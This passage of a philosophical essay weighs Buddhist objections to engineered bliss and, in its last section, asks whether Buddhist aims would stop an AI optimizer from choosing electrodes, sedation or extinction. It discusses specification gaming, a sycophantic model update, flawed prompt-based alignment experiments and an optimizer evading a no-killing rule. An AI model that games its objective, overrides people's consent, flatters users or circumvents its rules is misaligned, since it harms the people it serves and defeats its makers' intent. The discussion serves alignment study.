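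However, Clara can check. After breakfast she notices an itch and, with Mei's steadiness, watches it grow, change and fade. By lunchtime she has seen for herself that several feelings passed and she couldn't make them stay. If insight is mainly the ability to see this as it happens, it is more like speaking French than remembering a date, and Clara has it.

Her checking is worth something only if she could have discovered that she was wrong. If the surgeon installed a conviction so firm that she would explain away any evidence against it, watching the itch proves nothing. So it matters whether he copied Mei's ability to observe her experience or only her conclusions.

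The same question arises about Mei. "Everything conditioned passes away" goes beyond anything she could have observed in thirty years, and she spent those years among people who told her in advance what she would find. A sceptic could say that the monastery induced her belief just as a device would, only more slowly. Mei can answer that she was free to look and disagree, and that some nuns do leave, but the sceptic has a point that training is hard to tell from persuasion.

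The original craving remover does much less. It takes away the patient's craving but need not change how she understands anything. She may still assume that a mango could satisfy her permanently, though she no longer craves one. In a short discourse in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha distinguishes the liberation of mind that comes with the fading of lust from the liberation by wisdom that comes with the fading of ignorance. At best, the patient has only the liberation of mind.

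### Does awakening have to be earned?

Unlike Clara, Mei deserves admiration for her thirty years of effort, but that is a judgment about their pasts. The early texts describe people who reached liberation, or came close to it, with very little training under the Buddha.

In the *Udāna*, a collection of short stories with verses, an ascetic called Bāhiya, who wears bark clothes, wonders whether he is an arahant. A friendly deity tells him that he isn't and doesn't know how to become one. He travels a long way to find the Buddha, who is out collecting alms and twice tells him to wait. Bāhiya persists, because either of them might die first. The Buddha then tells him, in effect, to let what he sees be only what he sees, and to treat what he hears, senses and thinks in the same way, without finding himself in any of it. Bāhiya is fully liberated on the spot, and is killed by a cow shortly afterwards.

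Suppabuddha, the hero of *The Leper* in the same collection, has even less preparation. He is a poor man who approaches a crowd hoping for free food, finds the Buddha teaching there, and sits down to listen. The Buddha talks first about generosity, virtue, heaven and the drawbacks of sensual pleasure. Once Suppabuddha's mind is "ready, malleable, free from hindrances", the Buddha explains suffering and its end. As easily as clean cloth takes up dye, Suppabuddha understands that whatever arises also ceases. By the time a cow kills him too, he has reached stream-entry, the first stage of awakening, though not full liberation.

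These stories count against the claim that awakening has to take decades, but they don't show that anyone could awaken so quickly. The Buddha picked Suppabuddha out of a large audience as someone capable of understanding, and Bāhiya was already an ascetic. According to later commentaries, Bāhiya had also practiced strenuously in a previous life.

In both stories, though, the man listens to someone and understands what he hears. The engineer can point out that the Buddha's words also came from outside and must have changed the men's brains. But the words drew their attention to something they could then see for themselves, which ultrasound doesn't do.

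A device might still help prepare someone to understand. The Buddha prepared Suppabuddha's mind before teaching him what mattered most. If ultrasound, or one of the psychedelics used in the Zen retreats, could reliably make someone's mind calm and receptive, a teacher could then explain the rest. This is close to what Young says he wants, and it avoids the objection about knowledge because the student would still have to understand something.

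### Keeping it and using it

If the surgeon copied Mei's dispositions accurately, Clara's freedom from craving should be as stable as Mei's. Any difference would have to come from the rest of their lives. Mei lives with other nuns, who would probably tell her if she were fooling herself. Clara goes home to friends who think she has become strange and a husband who may have liked her old ambitions.

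Mei would also be a better teacher. She remembers what helped when her practice went badly in its third year, whereas Clara could only recommend the surgery. This difference would matter a great deal in the Mahāyāna traditions, where the ideal is to awaken for the sake of all beings, but it doesn't matter to Clara if she wants only to end her own suffering.

The patient with the original craving remover is less secure than either of them. According to Anālayo, people come to crave agreeable things because they mistake them for lasting and satisfying ones. If the operation has left that mistake in place, a Buddhist would expect her craving to return unless the surgery keeps suppressing it. Unlike the patient, Mei would recognize the first signs and know what to do about them, though she could teach the patient to do the same. With no craving to distract her, the patient might find the exercises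 unusually easy, or she might see no reason to do them.

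## Do the objections hold without rebirth and a transcendent nibbāna?

A traditional Buddhist could give that patient a reason to do the exercises, which is that she will be reborn and the effects of the surgery won't carry over into her next life. Many modern Buddhists think instead that a person's mind ends with her brain, and that nibbāna is only a very good psychological condition.

If they are right, the man with the raised baseline is much harder to argue with. Suppose he is treated at thirty and dies at ninety without another unhappy hour. Unlike the gods, he never falls into a worse life, because no life follows this one. An arahant who dies on the same day doesn't go anywhere better. It then seems fair to compare the arahant's freedom from craving with the man's sixty years of feeling wonderful by how good each life was to live.

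### If death is the end

Buddhists deny that a soul travels from one life to the next, so rebirth would have to be a causal process, as when one candle lights another. In *Buddhism, Naturalism, and the Pursuit of Happiness*, Goodman (2014) thinks this is consistent with the teaching that there is no self, but very implausible, because something would have to carry a great deal of information from a dying person to a new one. Nobody has detected a physical signal that does this, and it is hard to see how the signal would reach only one embryo, or how a fertilized egg could store the information.

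Westerhoff (2017), in *Buddhism without Reincarnation?*, argues that Buddhists can't do without rebirth. The Buddhist goal is the complete and permanent end of suffering. If the mind ended with the body, death alone would achieve that goal, and nobody would need ethics, meditation or wisdom. Westerhoff presumes no Buddhist would accept this, so he thinks Buddhism without rebirth is incoherent. He urges Buddhists to look for theories of mind that leave room for it. The philosopher Amod Lele, a Buddhist who rejects rebirth, quotes Westerhoff's argument in *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (2017).

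Lele compares that search to creation science. He thinks the argument exposes a different mistake, that of treating the end of suffering as the only goal. In *Beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), he recalls saying at age six that anyone who frees himself from sorrow also frees himself from joy. A life without joy didn't seem worth living to him then, and it still doesn't. In *Naturalized kammatic Buddhism* (2020), he concludes that people should have goals beyond nirvana. Death would end the pursuit of those goals along with suffering, so it is no substitute for a good life.

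This is a good answer to Westerhoff, but it supports Pearce's position. If joy is a reason to go on living, a Buddhist has to explain why the treated man's enormous joy should count for less than a monk's.

### Which objections are left

The table sorts the Buddhist objections to engineered bliss by the assumptions they rely on. The last column shows how strong each one is against the raised baseline if death is the end and nibbāna is a state of mind.

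| Objection | Needs rebirth? | Needs an unconditioned nibbāna? | Force against the raised baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The blissful fall into a worse life | Yes | No | None |
| Comfort wastes a rare chance to escape rebirth | Yes | No | None |
| No conditioned happiness compares with nibbāna | No | Yes | None |
| Craving persists | No | No | True, but it may never hurt him |
| The enjoyment rests on delusion | No | No | Depends on what he is wrong about |
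| Bliss is fragile | No | No | Depends on how reliable the treatment is |
| The blissful are indifferent to others | No | No | Depends on how he behaves |

The first objection needs rebirth but not karma, because any rebirth would end the man's bliss. Lele points out that even the cases Ian Stevenson collected and called "suggestive of reincarnation" give no evidence that a person's conduct affects her next life.

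The table has no separate row for conditioned suffering, because that objection is a kind of fragility if the treatment might fail, and if the treatment can't fail, the objection holds only if there is rebirth.

### Craving that never hurts

In a discourse that Harris cites, the Buddha compares craving to a famished dog gnawing a meatless bone smeared with blood. The comparison fits someone whom pleasure leaves unsatisfied, but nothing in the treated man's life obviously corresponds to the dog's hunger or the leper's worsening sores.

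Stephen Batchelor, a British writer and former monk, offers a version of the objection that doesn't depend on hunger. In *After Buddhism* (2015), he turns the four noble truths into four tasks: embracing suffering, letting go of the reactivity it provokes, seeing that reactivity stop, and cultivating a way of life. "Reactivity" is roughly his word for craving. Nirvana, for him, is the stopping of reactivity, even for a moment, which leaves a person free to respond in some other way, and a person can value that without believing in rebirth.

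On this reading, craving is bad partly because of what it makes people do. Suppose the treated man's firm offers him a promotion that would take him away from his children. He accepts because he craves the title, as he would have before the treatment. He feels fine about it and never reconsiders, but his children miss him. A naturalist can observe this sort of harm. It is a reason to help the man with his craving, but not to give him back his bad moods unless they had kept the craving in check.

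Batchelor's first task, to face suffering fully, is a more direct challenge. He doesn't expect suffering to end, since people will always fall ill, lose one another and die. Someone who has felt nothing below bliss for decades may be unable to face it. Pearce would ask why anyone should want to know a misery that no longer exists. Batchelor's defenders could answer that understanding is good in itself, or that other people still need someone who understands them, but neither answer is about the blissful person's own suffering.

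### What is he wrong about?

The treatment doesn't give the man any false beliefs. He knows that a doctor raised his mood and that his friends will die, and he needn't believe in a soul. If he is deluded, the mistake must lie deeper than his opinions. Goodman says it does, because people who sincerely deny that there is a self still act on an instinctive sense of one, which comes with a habit of favouring themselves.

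The philosopher Mark Siderits gives the best account of why this instinct might matter in a single life. In *Buddhism as Philosophy* (2007), he describes the suffering that concerns Buddhists as existential. Someone who treats her life as a story with herself at its centre despairs when she realizes that she will die. The cure is to see that a "person" is only a useful way of talking about a series of connected bodily and mental events. This problem doesn't depend on rebirth, because one death is enough to raise it.

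But the treated man doesn't despair. He may think of his death the way a guest thinks of the end of a very good party. On Siderits's account, he is still wrong about what he is, but his error no longer causes the suffering that made it worth correcting.

Some naturalists doubt that belief in a self is an error. Owen Flanagan, an American philosopher who wants to keep Buddhism but drop the supernatural, accepts that everything is impermanent but thinks persons are real, as social animals with bodies and characters. In a 2014 article about his book *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, he considers two explanations of why meditation might make people less selfish. It might let them see through the illusion of self, or it might alter their consciousness so that the self seems to be an illusion although it isn't. Flanagan favours the second explanation, and notes that it would embarrass Buddhists, who disapprove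 of false views.

If he is right, the nun who experiences herself as no one is the one who is deluded, even if the delusion has made her kind. A naturalist shouldn't rely heavily on the charge of delusion while this question is unsettled.

### How secure is he?

Harris quotes the Tibetan commentator Tsongkhapa, who says that even in painless moments, countless sufferings are on the verge of arising. Harris compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you, which is a bad job even if it is pleasant today.

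Goodman has a simple model that makes the worry more precise. Each person has an "acceptance window", the range of experiences she can accept without struggling against them, and she suffers when an experience falls outside it. She can suffer less because her experiences improve or because her window widens. Complete awakening would widen it to include every possible experience. The treated man's experiences have improved, but his window has not widened. As long as the treatment works, all his experiences fall within his window, as an arahant's do. If it fails, some of his will fall outside it and he will suffer, while an arahant could still accept any experience.

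So the size of the problem depends on the chance of failure. Suppose the treatment has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance that it fails at some point in sixty years is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the total is only 0.6%. Fragility is therefore a serious objection to an implant with a battery and wires, and a weak one to the treatment that Pearce hopes for.

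A naturalist also has to apply the objection to the arahant. In the early texts, her liberation can't be lost. But if it is a condition of her brain, a stroke or dementia might take it away, and her window could shrink like anyone else's. Without an unconditioned nibbāna, she and the treated man both depend on their brains staying as they are, though she is still better prepared for other kinds of bad luck.

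### Happiness from a pill

Flanagan's own objection concerns the kind of happiness Buddhists seek. In *Can a Naturalistic Buddhism Make You Happy?*, he describes someone who takes an aspirin for a headache and stops suffering, and asks whether she is happy. He gives up karma, rebirth and nirvana, but keeps an account of the world as a flow of events, a preference for experience over scripture, and an ethics of compassion. He thinks a good life consists largely of purpose and good relations with other people, which no brain scan could find because they aren't in anyone's head.

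The happiness Flanagan attributes to Buddhists normally comes from virtue, wisdom and meditation. Goodman discusses an accompanying rule that Flanagan calls the "normative exclusion thesis": good feelings don't count if someone gets them in a morally unacceptable way. A thief's delight in his loot would be an obvious case, but contentment from a pill is less obvious, since a patient who takes a safe pill hasn't wronged anybody. Flanagan can still say that her contentment isn't Buddhist happiness because it came from the wrong source. But if that is true only because of how he defines the term, Pearce can accept the definition without changing his own position.

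To say more, Flanagan needs to hold that virtue and friendship are worth having for their own sake. Plenty of people would agree, but his objection is then close to Nozick's, and it mostly doesn't apply to the treated man, who still has his friends and his work.

He might lack one thing, equanimity in the Buddhist sense, which is a way of living that includes compassion and an understanding of how things are. In a review of *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, Coseru endorses Flanagan's observation that calm feelings may dispose a person to be caring but don't amount to equanimity. The man's mood can't provide equanimity, but it doesn't prevent him from acquiring it.

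### What traditional Buddhists reply

Traditional Buddhists think these reconstructions concede too much. In his essay *Dhamma Without Rebirth?*, Bodhi insists that the suffering the Buddha set out to end is bondage to the cycle of birth and death. Without rebirth, the Buddha's diagnosis would be like a therapist's, explaining only why people are distressed and how to reduce that distress. Pearce would then be offering a rival therapy that, if it worked, would be much faster than decades of practice.

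They also reject the suggestion that the Buddha taught rebirth only because everyone around him believed in it. In *A Safe Bet*, a discourse translated by Thanissaro, the Buddha tells brahman householders about ascetics who teach that there is no next world and that good and bad actions have no results. He says these ascetics are wrong.

For people who aren't sure, he adds a wager. If there is no next world, a person who denied it "has made himself safe" after death. But someone who thinks actions have no results is likely to behave badly, so observant people will criticize him now. If there is a next world, he also faces a bad rebirth. Someone who accepts a next world and behaves well earns praise now and, if he is right, a heavenly rebirth later. Thanissaro compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to bet on God.

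The Kālāmas, whose visiting teachers all contradicted one another, received similar advice. The Buddha told them that a person whose mind is free of hostility and ill will has four assurances:

- If there is a next world where actions bear fruit, he will be reborn in a good place.
- If there isn't, he still lives at ease in this life.
- If evil comes to those who do evil, he has done none.
- If it doesn't, he is pure either way.

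Secular Buddhists often cite this discourse because it gives people a reason to practise even if they don't believe in rebirth. In *A Look at the Kalama Sutta*, Bodhi objects that the Kālāmas were not yet the Buddha's disciples, so he was giving them a starting point rather than his whole teaching. Thanissaro's discourse supports Bodhi, since the Buddha offers a wager and asserts that there is a next world in the same conversation. However, Thanissaro notes that nobody knows whether the passages with that assertion go back to the Buddha or were added later.

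Neither the wager nor the four assurances count against the raised baseline. Both concern conduct and ill will, and the treated man can still be honest, generous and friendly. If he is, he would have all four assurances as well as sixty years of bliss.

The Buddha also has a wager for people who doubt that existence can completely cease. In Thanissaro's summary, even if it can't, they might still be reborn among the formless gods. A naturalist can't fall back on rebirth. If she practises for decades and complete liberation turns out to be impossible, she has only the peace she found along the way, and the treated man may have had more.

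Bodhi and Thanissaro seem to be right about what the early texts teach. This should discourage naturalists from presenting their own version as what the Buddha meant, though it is not evidence that rebirth happens.

### Bliss while other people suffer

A bodhisattva has a reason, independent of her own fate, to refuse private bliss. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argues that if there is no self, suffering has no owner, so nobody has grounds for preventing only their own. Goodman draws a similar conclusion for Mahāyāna ethics, in which the welfare of all sentient beings is what ultimately matters. In a passage he translates, a bodhisattva loves every being as a merchant might love his only child.

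Someone who loved like that could hardly spend her days on the pleasure implant while children were ill. She might even object to the raised baseline, since the treated man can read about a famine and still enjoy his lunch. Śāntideva says that compassionate people cannot be happy while others are in pain, just as a person whose body is on fire cannot enjoy the pleasures of the senses. Harris cites this verse as evidence that bodhisattvas feel mental pain.

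But he can enjoy his lunch and still help. A doctor who stays cheerful on a cancer ward may last longer there than one who cries every night. And Buddhists who follow the discourse on the two darts can't require helpers to be distressed, since they believe an arahant is never distressed. If the treatment made people complacent, a bodhisattva would have a strong reason to refuse it, but nobody can test whether it does until someone has had it.

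Pearce also wants to treat everyone. Suppose he succeeds, and every creature on earth is blissful until it dies. If welfare depends only on how beings feel, the bodhisattva has nothing left to do, and she should have helped him. She has as much work as before if blissful beings still lack something, such as wisdom, but then she has to show that the lack is bad for them, which is the question the treated man already raised.

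She can't rely only on the aim of ending suffering. Lele points out that, without rebirth, the extinction of all life would achieve this aim. One of his readers mentions the *saṃsāramocakas*, or "liberators from saṃsāra", who supposedly killed living beings to free them, though only their opponents' texts describe them. To avoid endorsing extinction, a bodhisattva has to want beings to live well, not merely to stop suffering. By that standard, universal bliss is much better than extinction, even if it isn't the best result.

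She would still have a practical reason to worry about a blissful world. If the treatment didn't work on a child born there, he would depend on people who had never felt anything like his misery and might not recognize it.

### What a naturalist can claim

A naturalist can use nearly the whole Buddhist case against the pleasure implant, because a person like Portenoy's patient suffers from her craving in this life. But the naturalist can say with confidence only that the man with the raised baseline isn't liberated. His craving may lead him to hurt other people, and it will probably hurt him if the treatment fails, but the naturalist has no good grounds for saying he is suffering now.

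She can still advise him to practise. If he craved less, he would be better prepared for a failure, might be a better father, and could keep his good mood. Lele might worry that he would lose some joy along with his craving, but arahants still have pleasant feelings, which suggests that he needn't lose all of it.

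## Would Buddhist grounds stop an optimizer from choosing bliss?

That advice leaves the decision to the man. An AI system powerful enough to treat everybody might not ask for consent. Suppose its makers tell it to end suffering, and it is an optimizer, meaning that it searches its available actions for the one that best meets its objective. If it counts only bad feeling as suffering, it may favor electrodes, because fitting them could be far quicker than curing every illness and repairing every unhappy marriage.

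### Electrodes for everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard example in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system told to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom calls this a perverse instantiation, because it satisfies the goal as the programmers wrote it but defeats what they wanted. The system may fully understand what they wanted, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. He adds that it might be more efficient for the system to copy people's minds onto computers and replay a short recording of ecstasy for ever.

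Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already argued against the idea that happiness is all we want. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls a futurist who predicted pills that would give people the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take one. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he warns that leaving one value out of an AI system's goals could spoil the whole future. If the system lacked our dislike of boredom, for example, it might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated endlessly.

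*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses a version of Nozick's experience machine to argue against programming a superintelligence to maximize pleasure. Engineers offer to give you maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life and launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can interfere. Most people would turn this down, according to the post.

Researchers now often discuss the problem as specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Today's language models can tell that someone who asks to be happier doesn't want brain surgery. The more immediate worry is what their training rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback. Flattery is a very mild version of the electrode, but it also gives people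 a pleasant feeling instead of the help they wanted.

One response is to give the system several objectives. *PRISM* (Diamond, 2025) proposes seven moral viewpoints, from concern for survival to "nondual" thinking, and balances them using a method inspired by Pareto optimality. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative serves one viewpoint better without serving another worse. That test alone wouldn't exclude the electrodes, since an option that gives more pleasure than any other is Pareto-optimal however badly it does on everything else. Excluding them depends on Diamond's further requirement that no viewpoint be sacrificed disproportionately. This may well rule them out, but it would do so by protecting many values at once, not through anything specifically Buddhist.

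### What AI researchers have taken from Buddhism

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues take the bodhisattva as their model and propose that care drives intelligence. An agent that tries to relieve more kinds of suffering, further away and further into the future, has to understand more of the world.

This defines how widely an AI system should care, but not what would count as helping. Pearce cares just as widely, and he thinks helping means bringing about bliss.

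Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, build on Doctor's proposal. (Laukkonen also led the 2023 review of cessation.) They think external rules will fail once AI systems are much cleverer than the people who write them, and they want to build four principles into the systems themselves:

- mindfulness, or continuous monitoring of the system's own reasoning and subgoals
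- emptiness, or treating every goal and belief as provisional
- non-duality, or not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others
- boundless care for the flourishing of all beings

They express these in the mathematics of active inference, a theory on which a mind predicts what it will observe and acts to make its predictions come true. For boundless care, the system keeps the following quantity low:

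*F* = ∫ *q*(*s*, *w*, *u*) ln [ *q*(*s*, *w*, *u*) / ( *p*(*o* | *s*, *w*, *γ*) *p*(*s*, *w* | *u*) *p*(*u*) ) ] d*s* d*w* d*u*

*q* is the system's best guess about its own states *s*, other beings' well-being *w* and its possible policies *u*. The terms in the denominator are its model of how policies affect well-being and how well-being shows up in its observations *o*. *γ* sets how much weight the system gives to signs of distress. When *γ* is high, someone else's distress works like an error that the system has to correct.

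The formula does not specify what *w* measures or how the system may improve it. Comforting a crying child removes the signs of distress, but so does sedating her. Laukkonen and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration rather than a finished design. They also want the system to recognize that some suffering serves a longer-term purpose, as it can in raising a child. But a permanent electrode would also suppress the signs of distress in the long term.

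The Buddhist idea of emptiness might help by stopping the system from fixing on pleasure as its only goal. But if it made the system less attached to all its goals, the system would also be less attached to the goal of leaving people's brains alone.

In their main argument, they worry about systems that ignore suffering, like a climber so intent on reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured man. They never discuss electrodes, drugs or bliss as shortcuts there. An optimizer that hands out electrodes pays close attention to suffering but takes an easy way to relieve it. In one speculative passage, they even ground concern for others in the "intrinsic value of positive conscious experiences". That is closer to hedonism than to the early texts, and it would give an optimizer a reason to choose the pleasure implant.

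### The experiments

Laukkonen and colleagues tested a simple version of their idea by adding instructions to prompts. They tested GPT-4o on 100 requests from AILuminate, a collection designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Instructions added to the request | Average score | Significantly better than none? |
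| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | No |
| Questioning one's prior beliefs first | 68.9 | Yes |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | Yes |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | Yes |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | Yes |
| All four principles | 74.7 | Yes |

Using all four principles raised scores by 15 points, a large gain of 0.96 standard deviations. But 40% of each grade was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, so a model told to be compassionate could score higher without being any safer. An improvement of 38 points on those criteria alone would account for the whole gain. In one example, a man asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend leaving him. GPT-4o refused with and without the instructions, but with them it also talked about grasping and impermanence. Without a comparison to an equally long prompt that simply asked for kindness and caution, the results don't show that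 the Buddhist content mattered.

A later version of the paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, adds a test with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying the other. The reported effect on cooperation was over seven standard deviations. Shimo's *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling* describes a developer's attempt to repeat the test with three other models, where the effects were between 0.18 and 1.11 standard deviations. Each of these models played only once under each condition, so the attempt is weak evidence against the original result.

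Still, in one of Shimo's games, a small model called Qwen 2.5 faced an opponent that betrayed it every time. It cooperated only once without the instructions, but with them it cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds and lost by 96 points to 1. Shimo calls this "blind compassion". The instructions had asked for insight as well as care, but the model became more generous without becoming more discerning.

Neither kind of test covers how a model would end suffering, so neither shows whether these principles would make it reject a bliss machine.

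### The four devices as an optimizer would see them

If the makers define suffering as the Buddha did and tell the optimizer to end it, they still have to say what it should measure. The table lists four possible measures and shows whether each device would satisfy them. Its last column assumes there is no rebirth.

| Objective | Pleasure implant, always on | Raised baseline | Absorption inducer | Craving remover | Painless end of all life |
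| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bad feeling | Yes | Yes | While worn | No | Yes |
| No craving at any moment | Perhaps | No | Perhaps, while worn | Yes | Yes |
| No tendency to crave | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No tendency to crave and no delusion | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An optimizer that counted only moments of craving might leave a pleasure implant switched on. Its makers therefore have to count the dormant tendency to crave as well. The implant then achieves nothing, because its owner would crave as before if it were switched off. This objection holds even if the implant is free, safe and popular.

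The optimizer would also reject the absorption inducer as an end point, for the same reason. It might still use the headset as a teaching aid.

The raised baseline is harder to judge. It removes no craving, but it might change how many people go on to free themselves. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 would uproot their craving if left alone, but only 4 if treated, while the treatment would spare everyone decades of pain. An optimizer that counted only craving would withhold it. But pain is also *dukkha*, and the early texts give no way to weigh one person's liberation against another's migraines. The six lost liberations might outweigh everything else if there is rebirth, but if there isn't, refusing the treatment looks cruel. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the treatment could even increase liberations if cheerful people practise more.

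The craving remover meets the third objective completely, so an optimizer would try to give it to everyone. If the makers include delusion in the objective, the device falls short because its patient need not have understood anything, but it still comes closer than the other three. The objective doesn't require people's consent, which should worry them. By this measure, a woman who refuses because she wants to keep her ambition to write a novel is showing a symptom of craving. An optimizer for pleasure could dismiss her refusal just as easily, as status quo bias. The Buddha argued with Māgaṇḍiya and let him make up his own mind, but none of these objectives includes that way of teaching.

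### If "nothing felt" becomes the target

Every entry in the table's last column is yes, because a world without minds contains no pain, craving or delusion. Sāriputta also says that nibbāna is pleasant because nothing is felt. An optimizer that used this remark to rank outcomes would even prefer no experience to any experience, and might kill everyone or make them permanently unconscious.

Non-harming is the first Buddhist commitment against this. The monks' code describes a teaching that went wrong in much this way. The Buddha had praised meditation on the unattractiveness of the body and then gone into seclusion. Some monks became so disgusted with their bodies that they killed themselves or had someone kill them. When the Buddha returned and found the community smaller, he taught them to meditate on the breath instead. He also ruled that a monk who killed a human being would be expelled,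 and then extended the rule to encouraging anyone to die.

A rule like this limits how an optimizer may pursue its goal without changing the goal, so a clever system would search for ways around it. If it may not kill, it could anaesthetize everyone or prevent any more births. The makers could forbid those too, as harms. But if every feeling is suffering, taking feeling away does no harm by the goal's standard, so the makers need an idea of harm that doesn't come from the goal.

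Buddhists also reject annihilation as an aim. The usual account of the second noble truth includes craving for non-existence, along with craving for sensual pleasure and for existence. On this account, a person who longs for oblivion is still craving, but an optimizer might pursue extinction without longing for anything. A more effective objection is that beings who still craved would be reborn, which turns every yes in the last column into a no. This objection works only if the optimizer believes in rebirth and includes it in its understanding of the goal.

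The living arahant is the best safeguard because she is part of the goal. If success means beings who live without craving or delusion, a world with no living beings has not achieved it. According to tradition, the Buddha went on living and teaching for 45 years after his awakening. Sāriputta called the absence of feeling pleasant, but in verses attributed to him he is in no hurry to reach it. He longs for neither death nor life, and waits for his time as a hired worker waits for his wages.

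The makers could therefore tell the optimizer to produce as many such beings as possible. But it might then make billions of copies of one tranquil mind, which would not be much better than Bostrom's recording of ecstasy.

### Has the shortcut only moved?

A reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* foresaw this difficulty in 2011. He suspected that people who gave up on maximizing pleasure would make the same error "at a more sophisticated level", for instance by maximizing the brain activity that goes with wanting. The author replied that if they did, he would write another post to address it.

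A Buddhist optimizer could make the opposite mistake and minimize that activity, treating drugs that block dopamine as an easy cure for craving. But rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside food whose taste they still enjoy. Buddhists hold that the Buddha was free of craving, and he still ate, so the optimizer's makers would need a measure that distinguishes craving from the ordinary motivation to eat. The studies of meditators don't provide one.

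Still, the Buddhist grounds for rejecting bliss explain why pleasant feeling is the wrong target, so unlike a list of forbidden devices, they apply to any method of producing it, including methods nobody has invented yet. But knowing why pleasant feeling is the wrong target doesn't make another one safe to optimize, and craving is not a safe target.

The system's makers might do better to treat the arahant as a model for its conduct. In the early texts, an arahant is incapable of deliberately killing, stealing or lying. A system that behaved like an arahant would not kill people to end their craving, and it would not need a separate rule to stop it. Laukkonen and colleagues want something like this, and they think a system could act as an enlightened person would even if it had no conscious experience. Training such a system is difficult because someone has to grade its conduct, and a grader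 can easily mistake a compassionate tone for wisdom.
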